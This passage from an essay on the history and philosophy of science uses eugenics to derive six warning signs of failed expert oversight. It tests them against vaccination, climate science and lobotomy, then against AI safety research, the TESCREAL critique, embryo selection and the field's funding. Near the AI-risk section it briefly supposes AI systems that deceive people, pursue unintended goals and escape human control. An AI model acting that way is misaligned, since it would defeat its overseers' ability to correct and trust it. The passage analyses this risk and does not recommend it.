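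Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject this conclusion. They fear that social values would encourage wishful thinking and make scientific disagreements harder to resolve. Pearson's study of Jewish schoolchildren illustrates that danger. The paper also reviews older objections from Richard Jeffrey, who argued that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave its acceptance to others, and Isaac Levi, who separated accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. But even on Levi's view, the consequences of a mistake matter when deciding whether to act, including whether to pass a sterilisation law, and the test needs only this weaker claim.

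The effect on the standard of proof is easy to calculate. Suppose a policy brings a benefit B if the theory behind it is true and does harm C if the theory is false. If the theory has probability p, acting is better than doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the harm and the benefit are equal, the theory only has to be more likely than not. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the theory's probability has to exceed 90 per cent. The threshold would drop back to 50 per cent if officials could later undo eight-ninths of that harm, but a sterilised woman had almost no prospect of that. The formula also understates the case against sterilisation, because it counts harm only if the theory is false, and she loses the chance to have children even if it is true.

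On eugenicists' own theory, waiting ten years for better evidence would not have been very dangerous, unlike waiting that long to act on a smallpox outbreak. They objected that waiting was dangerous because people they considered unfit were multiplying. But their theory implied that one generation of selection would reduce feeblemindedness by only 10 to 17 per cent, depending on how common it was. Ten years is roughly a third of a generation, so the delay would have meant forgoing a reduction of 3 to 6 per cent.

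Torsten Wilholt extends the argument to scientists who rely on one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) explains. Anyone who uses a colleague's result also depends on how that colleague weighed false positives against false negatives. A Vineland field worker faced no consequences for wrongly marking a dead servant as feebleminded, and East and Punnett then built their calculations on such judgements.

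### Six signs

Six yes-or-no questions follow from these ideas. A yes is a warning.

- Self-judged evidence: do the policy's advocates also decide whether the evidence for it is good enough, with nobody independent able to overrule them?
- Unchecked measure: do officials decide cases by a number or grade without checking that it still serves the stated aim?
- No voice: do the people who bear the cost lack any practical way to refuse, or to contest the decision before someone independent?
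- Permanent loss: if the theory proved false, would a typical person subjected to the policy be left with a serious loss that nobody could repair?
- Unanswered criticism: have advocates admitted a specific error, or failed to answer it, and carried on as before?
- Fixed recommendation: after a main reason for the policy failed, did advocates keep the policy and supply a different reason?

The warning signs "self-judged evidence", "no voice" and "unanswered criticism" are ways of failing Longino's conditions. "Permanent loss" comes from the idea of inductive risk, and "unchecked measure" from Nguyen's account of value capture. "Fixed recommendation" draws on Douglas's distinction between two roles for values. She allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to be a reason for accepting the conclusion. Critics object that the same decision can come from either role.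 The question about recommendations avoids this problem because it can be answered from what advocates did, without knowing their motives.

The question about criticism is whether advocates dealt with a specific error, because nobody in 1915 could have known which critics would turn out to be right.

| Sign | What an insider could have known by 1915 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judged evidence | Davenport's Office trained the field workers, interpreted their reports and published the results | Yes |
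| Unchecked measure | Institutions graded people by "mental age", although Binet had warned against treating a child's score as fixed | Yes |
| No voice | Indiana's law of 1907 gave inmates no hearing | Yes |
| Permanent loss | Surgeons had no dependable way to reverse a sterilisation | Yes |
| Unanswered criticism | Davenport kept the single-gene theory after Heron listed impossible entries in his tables | Yes |
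| Fixed recommendation | Pearson and Jaederholm found no natural boundary between "defective" and normal children, and Pearson then asked experts to agree on one for segregating them | Yes |

Two of these answers are debatable. Courts in New Jersey and Iowa had already struck down sterilisation laws, so a few people got a hearing, though most inmates never reached a court. In 1915 there was also little evidence that the recommendation would stay the same if the argument for it changed. That evidence became much stronger in the 1930s, when the Eugenics Society changed its argument for sterilisation but kept the policy.

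A full score for eugenics is weak evidence that the questions work, because anyone who knows how eugenics turned out can write questions that it fails. The comparison cases are a harder test of the questions.

### Smallpox vaccination

Laughlin and Holmes both defended sterilisation by comparing it to compulsory vaccination. Doctors and officials promoted both policies, the law imposed both on people who objected, and poor families had the most trouble avoiding either.

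Parliament made infant vaccination compulsory in England in 1853. An observer in 1880 would have had good reason to worry. Magistrates could fine parents repeatedly for the same child, and some parents went to prison. The government's medical officers both promoted vaccination and interpreted the figures on how well it worked. Public vaccinators often took material from one child's arm to use on the next, and continued to do so after doctors reported in 1871 that this could spread syphilis. Local officials counted vaccination certificates, though the aim was to prevent smallpox.

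So four of the six answers were yes, even though the vaccine worked. The other two were no, because vaccination left most people with only a sore arm and a scar, although it seriously harmed a few, and because doctors changed their advice when the evidence went against them. Early vaccinators had promised lifelong protection, but later epidemics showed that immunity faded, so doctors recommended a second dose. People could test this explanation, even if a sceptic might have called it an excuse. Germany made revaccination compulsory for schoolchildren in 1874, and smallpox deaths there became rare.

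England then corrected most of the faults. From 1889 to 1896 a royal commission that included opponents of compulsion heard evidence from both sides, including from the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who thought vaccination useless. The majority upheld vaccination but recommended an end to repeated penalties. In 1898 Parliament banned the arm-to-arm method and let parents apply for an exemption on grounds of conscience, and from 1907 it required only a simple declaration. One fault remained, because officials still relied on an unchecked measure, the number of vaccination certificates, although Leicester, where most parents refused vaccination, had kept smallpox deaths low mainly by isolating patients and their contacts.

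### Crichton's comparison with climate science

In *Why Politicized Science Is Dangerous*, an appendix to his 2004 thriller *State of Fear*, Michael Crichton compared eugenics with global warming. He first described eugenics without naming it, as a theory that warned of a crisis, had the support of leading scientists, politicians and celebrities, received research money from philanthropies and was taught in schools. He denied that the two were the same, but wrote that "the similarities are not superficial". Others used the comparison less carefully. A 2007 opinion article in The Washington Times called it brilliant and recalled the "few lonely voices" who had opposed eugenics.

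Nearly everything on Crichton's list is also true of smallpox vaccination, or any other research that has won public support. Prestige, funding and a place in the curriculum therefore can't distinguish good science from bad, and none of the six questions is about them.

Two of Crichton's complaints are more relevant. He objected to vague terms such as "sustainability". Vague terms did a great deal of damage in eugenics, but a vague political slogan does not make temperature readings vague. He also claimed that scientists were suppressing open discussion, and offered as proof that many outspoken critics of the climate consensus were retired professors with no grants to lose. Sandalow (2005), in *Michael Crichton and Global Warming*, replied that Crichton had given no evidence beyond assertion and should submit his case for peer review. *Bad Fiction, Worse Science*, a review in Issues in Science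 and Technology, called his picture of the field "one-sided" and "error-ridden".

Oreskes had just published a survey of 928 climate papers. *Why Trust Science?* (Rosenberg 2019), an interview about her book of that name, reports that 75 per cent accepted explicitly or implicitly that people were causing global warming, 25 per cent took no position, and none disagreed. This is good evidence of agreement, but it could not settle Crichton's charge, because someone who already suspected suppression would expect to find no dissenting papers.

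A better way to check the charge is to follow what happened to one objection. Crichton suggested that growing cities had warmed the thermometers near them. Sandalow describes how researchers had examined this, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, estimating that urban heat caused at most 0.05°C of the rise between 1900 and 1990, about a tenth of the total. The oceans had also warmed, and glaciers far from any city were melting. The objection was partly right, and scientists measured its effect. Nobody at the Eugenics Record Office did the same with Heron's objections.

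Crichton also pointed out that temperatures fell between 1940 and 1970 while greenhouse gases rose. Climate scientists answered that volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun and other influences also affect temperature. Researchers can measure eruptions and sunlight separately from temperature, which distinguishes this answer from Pearson's change of standard when the glands turned out healthy. Pearson and Moul had no separate evidence that a lower death rate meant a less efficient population.

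The question about self-judged evidence is harder to answer for climate science. Climate scientists write the IPCC's reports, so in a sense they are judging their own field. However, governments, including those of oil exporters that would prefer weaker conclusions, approve the summaries line by line. In 2001 George W. Bush's White House, which opposed the Kyoto treaty on emissions, asked the US National Academy of Sciences for a separate review. The Academy concluded that human activity had probably caused most of the recent warming, though natural variation might explain a significant part of it.

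People who would pay more for fuel can vote, and oil companies can lobby, so those who bear the cost of climate policy can influence it. Governments can repeal a carbon tax, though they can't always restore the jobs lost because of it. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so doing nothing is the harder mistake to reverse.

Climate policy does have an unchecked measure. Under the Kyoto treaty, Russia had spare emission allowances because its industry had collapsed after 1990. Another country could buy them and meet its own target without any new cut in emissions.

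### Which signs discriminate?

| Sign | Eugenics, 1915 | Vaccination in England, 1880 | Vaccination in England, 1907 | Climate science, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unchecked measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No voice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Permanent loss | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unanswered criticism | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed recommendation | Yes | No | No | No |

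The unchecked measure does not help tell eugenics apart from sound science, because every case has one. Any large organisation that handles many cases is likely to rely on simple numbers. In Nguyen's main example, American law schools dropped missions such as serving poor communities because a magazine's ranking formula did not count them. Students lost something as a result, but no false theory was involved.

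Three warning signs distinguish eugenics from well-supervised science: its supporters judged their own evidence, the people affected had no say, and criticism went unanswered. But English vaccination showed the same signs in 1880. They indicate bad oversight, and a badly supervised programme can still be right about the facts. The signs are most informative when followed over time. English vaccination had lost all three within 27 years, while American eugenics still had them in 1927, when the Supreme Court ruled against Buck.

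Permanent loss and the fixed recommendation set eugenics apart from vaccination at both dates and from climate science. Permanent loss doesn't show whether a theory is true, since surgeons amputate limbs on excellent evidence, but it helps people decide how much evidence to demand. The fixed recommendation is the best of the six warning signs for judging whether advocates are following the evidence, but it often takes years to appear.

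### Hindsight and too few cases

Three examples are a weak basis for a test. A question unrelated to the quality of the science, with answers as random as coin tosses, would still flag eugenics and clear the other two examples one time in eight. Someone who tried forty such questions would expect to find five that seemed to work.

Lobotomy is a new case on which to test the signs. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced this brain operation for mental illness in 1935, judged the results himself after a short follow-up, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. Many patients had no real say, and nobody could repair the damage. But most hospitals gave up the operation within a few years of the arrival of antipsychotic drugs in the 1950s, so it is hard to call their recommendation fixed. A fixed recommendation was the sign that looked most telling in the table, and relying on it could have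 meant missing lobotomy.

A better warning sign is the combination of permanent loss and advocates who judge their own evidence. This combination was present in both eugenics and lobotomy, but is absent from vaccination and climate science. An insider could also have checked for it as soon as Indiana passed its law. It would still miss some disasters, such as Crichton's other example, Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and used farmers' questionnaires in place of proper trials of his methods. Lysenko judged his own evidence, but his method of chilling seeds did no lasting harm to anyone. The damage came from the power he gained over Soviet farming and biology.

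### Minorities who cite eugenics

An anti-vaccination campaigner in 1880 could have pointed to four of the six signs. He would have been right about the fines, the syphilis and the official figures, but wrong about the vaccine. A warning sign is therefore a reason to demand a particular remedy, such as independent review or a right to refuse, but not to conclude that the experts are mistaken. The royal commission and the conscience clause were such remedies, and neither required anyone to deny that vaccination prevents smallpox.

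Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, uses a more recent case to examine Longino's rule about including dissenters. President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa gave new prominence to a few researchers who denied that HIV causes AIDS. His government delayed treatment, and a great many people died. Longino's conditions do not require scientists to treat such dissenters as equals indefinitely, because critics must also meet the shared standards. Heron met those standards by naming the tables and counting the exceptions. Mbeki's dissidents had received detailed answers years before and kept repeating their claims, so the charge of leaving criticism unanswered fits them better than it fits the scientists they attacked.

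Experts can also fail by weakening their own criticism too much. In the 1970s the Genetics Society of America spent about three years preparing a statement on race and intelligence. Serpico (2021), in *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy*, studied the unpublished drafts. The earliest draft attributed past discriminatory policies partly to geneticists' silence. It also stated in capital letters that there was no convincing evidence of a genetic difference in intelligence between races. Members objected, and each revision became more impartial and less informative. The final statement appeared only in the society's own journal, in 1976, and had little influence. Serpico thinks the dilution was probably part of the reason. Unanswered criticism can't serve as a warning sign if the criticism doesn't say what advocates got wrong.

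### Williams on unrecognised catastrophe

Oreskes told Rosenberg that Crichton's reasoning was "completely illogical", because the errors of one group of scientists prove nothing about a different group a hundred years later. She is right that they prove nothing, but a long record of past errors can still be evidence that people are making some error now, though it doesn't show which one.

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our own society is doing serious wrong on a large scale, and that many of its members share responsibility for it. His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right, and it would be odd if ours were an exception. He counts mistakes about facts as well as mistakes about morality, so eugenics would qualify on either ground.

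His second argument is about probability. Suppose people are 95 per cent confident that each of fifteen practices, such as imprisonment or the treatment of animals, is not a catastrophe. If the fifteen questions are independent, the chance that all the practices are acceptable is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, rising to 86 per cent if confidence in each is 99 per cent. Williams thinks his own numbers are cautious, because a full list would be much longer.

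People cannot guard against every error on such a list, because guarding against one can increase the risk of another. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars, for example, or too few. Williams therefore recommends that societies prepare more generally, by treating intellectual progress as urgent, encouraging disciplines to talk to one another, and saving money to compensate victims they have not yet recognised. They should also keep their laws easy to change, for instance with sunset clauses, which end a law automatically unless legislators renew it.

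The history of eugenics supports much of this. Most geneticists stayed out of the dispute over mental tests, which is the kind of gap between disciplines that Williams wants to close. Expiry dates on the sterilisation laws in North Carolina and Japan would have forced legislators to defend them decades earlier. But a legislature willing to change its laws can only prevent future sterilisations, so protecting the people already sterilised would have required someone to demand better evidence before they were operated on.

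Williams also says that society should consider much harsher measures if there were reason to think they would speed up progress. His examples include giving up some privacy, concentrating education on the most talented children, and shifting medicine towards keeping people productive instead of prolonging the lives of the old and dying. The last proposal would raise several of the warning signs, because productivity would determine who was treated and very ill patients would have little power to object. Reversing the policy later would not help patients who had already died without treatment. Williams admits that extreme measures "may turn out to be among those needing future reversal", but thinks the risk may be justified.

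## Does AI safety research descend from eugenics?

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. Like eugenicists, many of them make claims about humanity's long-run future. Some critics say the field grew out of eugenics.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known case for this in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Their main target is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined system that would match or exceed people at most mental tasks. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and that its supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Their argument has four steps:

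- Eugenicists, most notably Julian Huxley, developed transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits.
- Transhumanists started or shaped several later movements.
- People from those movements made AGI a goal and paid for much of the early work on building it and making it safe.
- Racism, contempt for disabled people and similar attitudes passed down the same line, and they affect the systems that people now build.

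TESCREAL is an acronym for the movements involved. Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to transform the world, and Cosmists want posthuman minds to spread through space. Rationalists, whose community centres on the blog LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can, and longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the two of them invented the acronym because they were tired of listing each person's affiliations.

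### Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

The first step, from eugenics to transhumanism, is sound. Julian Huxley helped recruit British geneticists for the Eugenics Society in 1927 and was its president from 1959 to 1962. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, finds the word "transhumanism" in a private note Huxley wrote on 11 February 1951. Huxley took "transhuman" from T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and proposed "Transhumanism for the religion of the future". Many writers instead date the word to 1927 or 1957.

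He had wanted such a religion partly for eugenic reasons. In 1936 he complained that people rejected artificial insemination by selected donors because they vaguely felt it was unnatural, and he called for an attitude as powerful as a religious one to replace that feeling. He also hoped to spread what he called "genes for social virtues", such as altruism and readiness to cooperate.

The second step is weaker. Modern transhumanists rarely cite Huxley at length, and Dunér thinks the wider trends he drew on would probably have taken the same course if he had never coined the word. But she finds that some of his ideas recur. For example, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for small societies and can't cope with threats such as nuclear war, so people may need biomedical enhancement. Dunér calls this virtually identical to Huxley's argument.

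But Huxley thought about the species, while the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements. They also imagined a future of minds in machines, which Huxley never did. That idea came partly from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and so did some of the worry about AI. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

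### Bostrom's email and his list of risks

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom connects more of these movements than almost anyone else. He posted to the Extropians' mailing list as a student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, helped found longtermism, and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the dangers of AI.

In 1996, when Nick Bostrom was 23, he wrote to the Extropians mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people. He also used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought others would hear the claim. Torres found the email and published part of it in the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Bostrom had already posted the email himself, with an apology, after hearing that someone was searching the archive.

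In *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January 2023, Bostrom wrote that he "completely" repudiated the email and that it did not represent his views "then or now". He blamed unequal schooling, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive skills. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, and he left the question to others. Oxford University investigated and, according to a passage Bostrom quotes from its findings, told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

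Many readers were less satisfied. In *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, one commenter said the apology read as though he might still hold such views to some degree. The apology is much clearer about the slur than about the factual claim. Bostrom could have said that nobody had shown his 1996 claim to be true.

Torres also cites Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which lists "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement seemed to go with lower fertility in some places, so people might evolve to be "less brainy but more fertile". Fisher had worried about much the same thing ninety years earlier.

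Torres leaves out the next three paragraphs, in which Bostrom gave reasons to discount the danger: IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, parents would soon be able to choose genes linked to intelligence, and human evolution was too slow to matter before other developments made the issue moot. So he proposed no action on birth rates. But he took the old worry seriously enough to list it, and one of his reasons for dismissing it was a new way of selecting for intelligence. According to Truthdig, he and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated the claim about fertility in 2017, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which compared the vocabulary scores of black and white Americans.

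Torres collects similar remarks by other prominent people in these circles. The blogger Scott Alexander, for instance, wrote publicly that dysgenic decline is real but probably too slow to be "apocalyptic". The quotations show that some influential people hold or tolerate hereditarian views, but not how common those views are, because Torres went looking for them and had no comparison group. Torres writes, "Once you start looking for instances, they begin to appear everywhere." The British committee of 1934 made nearly the same remark when it criticized Goddard's field workers.

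### Shared money and people

Good evidence supports the third step. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to Gebru and Torres's paper, lists the main payments. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former Extropian, founded the institute in 2000, and it became an early centre of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted $30 million to OpenAI. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million of the $704 million Anthropic raised in its first year. In Oxford, Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

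Some entries are much weaker. Globaia lists a grant of about $5 million under Elon Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit whose director advises xAI.

These payments show that a small network of people strongly influenced which AI work went ahead, but not that the donors were paying for eugenic ideas. To complete the third and fourth steps, someone would have to find a case where a funder's beliefs about heredity changed a decision in AI research.

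Citations are even weaker evidence, because people can use someone's work without sharing their other views. Penrose used Fisher's statistics but was not a eugenicist. Yet People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes Gebru saying that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, on the grounds that he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom.

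### Counting race in safety papers

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Serena Oduro try to measure what AI safety research leaves out. They adopt Gebru and Torres's account of the field's eugenic ancestry and add an idea from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. They conclude that a field which claims to protect humanity will count some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as mere "bias".

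Researchers used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total in those years. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The model put a paper on social bias in language models under "ethics" unless the paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three other measures that they say do not depend on the labels. One is how often safety papers mention race, but that does depend on which papers the model labeled as safety. A better measure is how many papers focused on race describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Only three of 254 did, though the people who chose the papers' wording were mostly not safety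 researchers.

The study also has no figures on race for ordinary technical papers. Without them, nobody can tell whether safety researchers mention race less often than other AI researchers do.

Silva and Oduro's most useful finding concerns safety researchers' methods. Several papers reported that filters for toxic language, and in one case the training meant to make a model behave well, worked badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were published as ethics research, so people who build such safeguards could easily miss them. That is a good reason for the two fields to read each other's work, whether or not AI safety descends from eugenics.

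### What would a proven line of descent show?

The usual reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Huxley's career illustrates this. He was the first director-general of UNESCO, which went on to publish the statements on race, and he wrote *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis*. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, says that he "personifies the conjunction of genetics, eugenics, and the modern synthesis". If his eugenics discredited everything he helped to start, it would discredit evolutionary biology as well. Human genetics and bioethics have even closer ties to eugenics. *The Bare Replacement* documents support for it in both fields after 1945.

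The argument that AI could be dangerous also involves no claim about heredity. The argument is that people may build systems more capable than themselves, that these systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people may be unable to stop them. Critics answer that the word "intelligence" brings in the old idea of ranking minds on a single scale. Some writers on AI do rely on that idea when they compare a future system to a person with an enormous IQ. But the argument doesn't need it, because researchers can test separately whether a system can break into computers, deceive people or carry out a long plan.

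The reply is less convincing when people have to take experts on trust. Most members of the public cannot check an estimate of the risk from AI, so they reasonably want to know who produced it and what those people tend to assume. Proof that AI safety research descends from eugenics would justify caution about particular assumptions, such as that a future with more intelligence is better, or that humanity would waste its "potential" by staying as it is. It would not show that any of these assumptions is false, and it would not change whether an AI system is dangerous.

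Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on ancestry, and someone could accept it while still thinking they are wrong about Huxley. They argue that because engineers test a product against a defined use, nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They recommend building systems for specific tasks instead.

### Who holds these views, and do they agree?

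Another reply is that many AI safety researchers hold none of these views. This is very likely true, though nobody seems to have surveyed them about heredity. Torres concedes that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds these views, and Globaia says that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 72 per cent of the safety papers were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave, none of which requires a view about posthumans.

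But Gebru and Torres's claim is mainly about the people who set goals and fund the work. Most members of the Genetical Society did not join the Eugenics Society either, and this did little to limit the influence of Balfour or Fisher. The innocence of ordinary researchers therefore doesn't clear the leaders, though it is a reason not to describe the whole field as eugenic.

Others object that the acronym groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want governments to forbid it. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes them as "distinct but overlapping communities". Torres answers that the two camps share a vision of a digital, spacefaring future and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That could well be true of their leaders, and rival groups can have a common origin. But in the same conversation, Gebru said the rationalist,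 effective altruist and longtermist part of the bundle "does not have to be transhumanist", though she thought longtermists often seemed to be. An effective altruist can buy malaria nets without accepting Huxley's transhumanism. And if the label covers both people who want to race ahead and people who want to stop, a government can learn very little from it about what either group wants it to do.

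### Embryo selection as a response to AI

Eugenics and concern about AI come closest in proposals to make people more intelligent so that they can handle the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they suggest using the time to increase human intelligence. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at their institute, helped start the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology for choosing children's genes.

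The simplest method is embryo selection. A couple using IVF has several embryos tested and implants the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. Truthdig reports that a 2014 paper by Bostrom estimated a possible gain of up to 130 IQ points if scientists used stem cells to breed new embryos from the selected ones and repeated this ten times.

A single round would achieve far less. Suppose one couple's embryos differ in their genetic potential for test scores with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that the score correlates at r with the real differences. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is

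1.54 × r × 7.5

That comes to about 11.5 points with a perfect score (r = 1) and about 3.5 with r = 0.3. Like Fisher's 17 per cent, the higher figure depends on an assumption that a campaigner could easily leave out.

Advocates' main proposed safeguard is parental choice. Benson-Tilsen calls his version "genomic liberty" and wants parents, not governments, to decide. In his apology, Bostrom said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured wide choice for parents, including some enhancements. He noted that clinics in Britain and the United States already screen embryos. The Transhumanist FAQ, which he mostly wrote, condemns the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and their assumptions about race and class. Some transhumanists have asked for more. In *The Specter of Eugenics*, Abbott (2013) urged the movement to reject biological determinism and pursue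 social justice by social means.

Choice makes a moral difference. Under a rule of parental choice, Virginia could not have sterilised Carrie Buck. But a voluntary programme can still be eugenics, since Galton's own proposals in 1904 were voluntary. Torres argues that a "liberal" eugenics would in practice restrict freedom and make societies more uniform. This can happen without physical force, as it did in Sweden. An insurer, for example, could put pressure on parents by charging more to cover unscreened children. But clinics have screened embryos for serious diseases since the 1990s without any government making it compulsory, so the outcome Torres predicts is not inevitable.

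The child has no say in embryo selection or editing, but how much that matters depends on the method. If the score used to select an embryo is wrong, the parents still have a child they might have had anyway. If scientists make a mistake while editing an embryo's genes, the child may pass the damage on. Editing therefore needs much stronger evidence than selection does, and somebody other than the company selling it should judge that evidence.

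Parental choice also doesn't address the AI proposal's unusual purpose. Defenders of enhancement usually appeal to the child's interests or the parents' wishes. People who want more brilliant researchers in order to control AI hope to benefit humanity, as Galton did when he proposed dowries for promising couples. Parents may not share that hope, and a campaigner who does has a reason to be disappointed when they choose differently. The plan is also slow. A child selected this year would need more than twenty years to become a researcher, so the plan could help only if governments stopped the development of dangerous AI for about that long.

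## Does AI safety research show the same warning signs?

The six questions used to identify the warning signs in eugenics are about what advocates do, so anyone can ask them of AI safety researchers without first settling where the field came from. These researchers recommend policies ranging from incident reports and outside audits to a worldwide halt, and the answers depend on which policy they are defending. AI companies should face the same questions because they also ask the public to accept risks now for the sake of a much better future, and they have far more money than the researchers do.

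### Who judges the evidence?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the field's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their introduction, they imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums' debates about how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Someone who learned the subject this way might rarely meet a reviewer who doubted its starting assumptions.

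Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation was giving large sums to AI safety. Some computer science professors used the foundation's money to buy themselves out of teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Their names could make the field look broader than it was, much as Herbert Jennings's paper on single-celled organisms made the 1921 eugenics congress look broader.

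Ahmed and colleagues described only one community, so their study can't show that it is more closed than other young fields. Their paper and Gebru and Torres's both appeared in a special journal issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work, as one of the editors told Hendrix. These critics of a closed community therefore also relied on a fairly small group to review their work.

The field's money is concentrated too. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the effective altruists' forum, includes these four funders:

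| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, supplied 82 per cent of what these four funders gave in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 59 per cent in 2026, though some money may be counted twice because funders give through one another. For comparison, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) describes a round of about $34 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of it for AI. People in the field have noticed the concentration of funding. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that the number of grantmakers is a poor measure of concentration because their relative size also matters.

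Much of the new money comes from AI companies or their shareholders. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the field's established donors also have a large stake in AI. Mary Harriman's railway fortune, by contrast, did not depend on whether Davenport was right about heredity. A safety researcher whose grants rise and fall with AI shares has some reason to avoid conclusions that would ruin the companies, such as that they should stop. The same researcher may also have friends and colleagues who expect alarming results, but these opposing pressures won't necessarily cancel out.

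Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how often outsiders check a research team's work. Navaie read ten papers on alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations properly, and four reported how their methods performed in the worst case or under attack.

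Ten papers are very few. When a researcher finds no cases in a sample of n, the usual 95 per cent interval (Wilson's method) still runs up to

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

which is 27.8 per cent for n = 10. So as many as a quarter of alignment papers might cite an outside check. Navaie also coded all ten alone, while proposing a code of practice to fill the gap. And a paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do, so new papers would score badly in most sciences. Navaie gives no figure for any other field. A larger study, with at least thirty papers and a second coder, is under way and should be much better evidence.

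Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reaches a similar conclusion by interviewing researchers. Many publish first on LessWrong or the more selective Alignment Forum, where new members must earn existing members' trust. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, objects that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. His complaint is reasonable, but a quick discussion among people who know one another can't replace scrutiny from a hostile reader. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism of the field was paid for with the field's own money.

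AI companies face less outside scrutiny and have more to lose from it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. Another former researcher said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. These are anonymous recollections of one company, but if they are accurate, readers of its published research would see only a selection of its findings, as readers of *Eugenical News* did.

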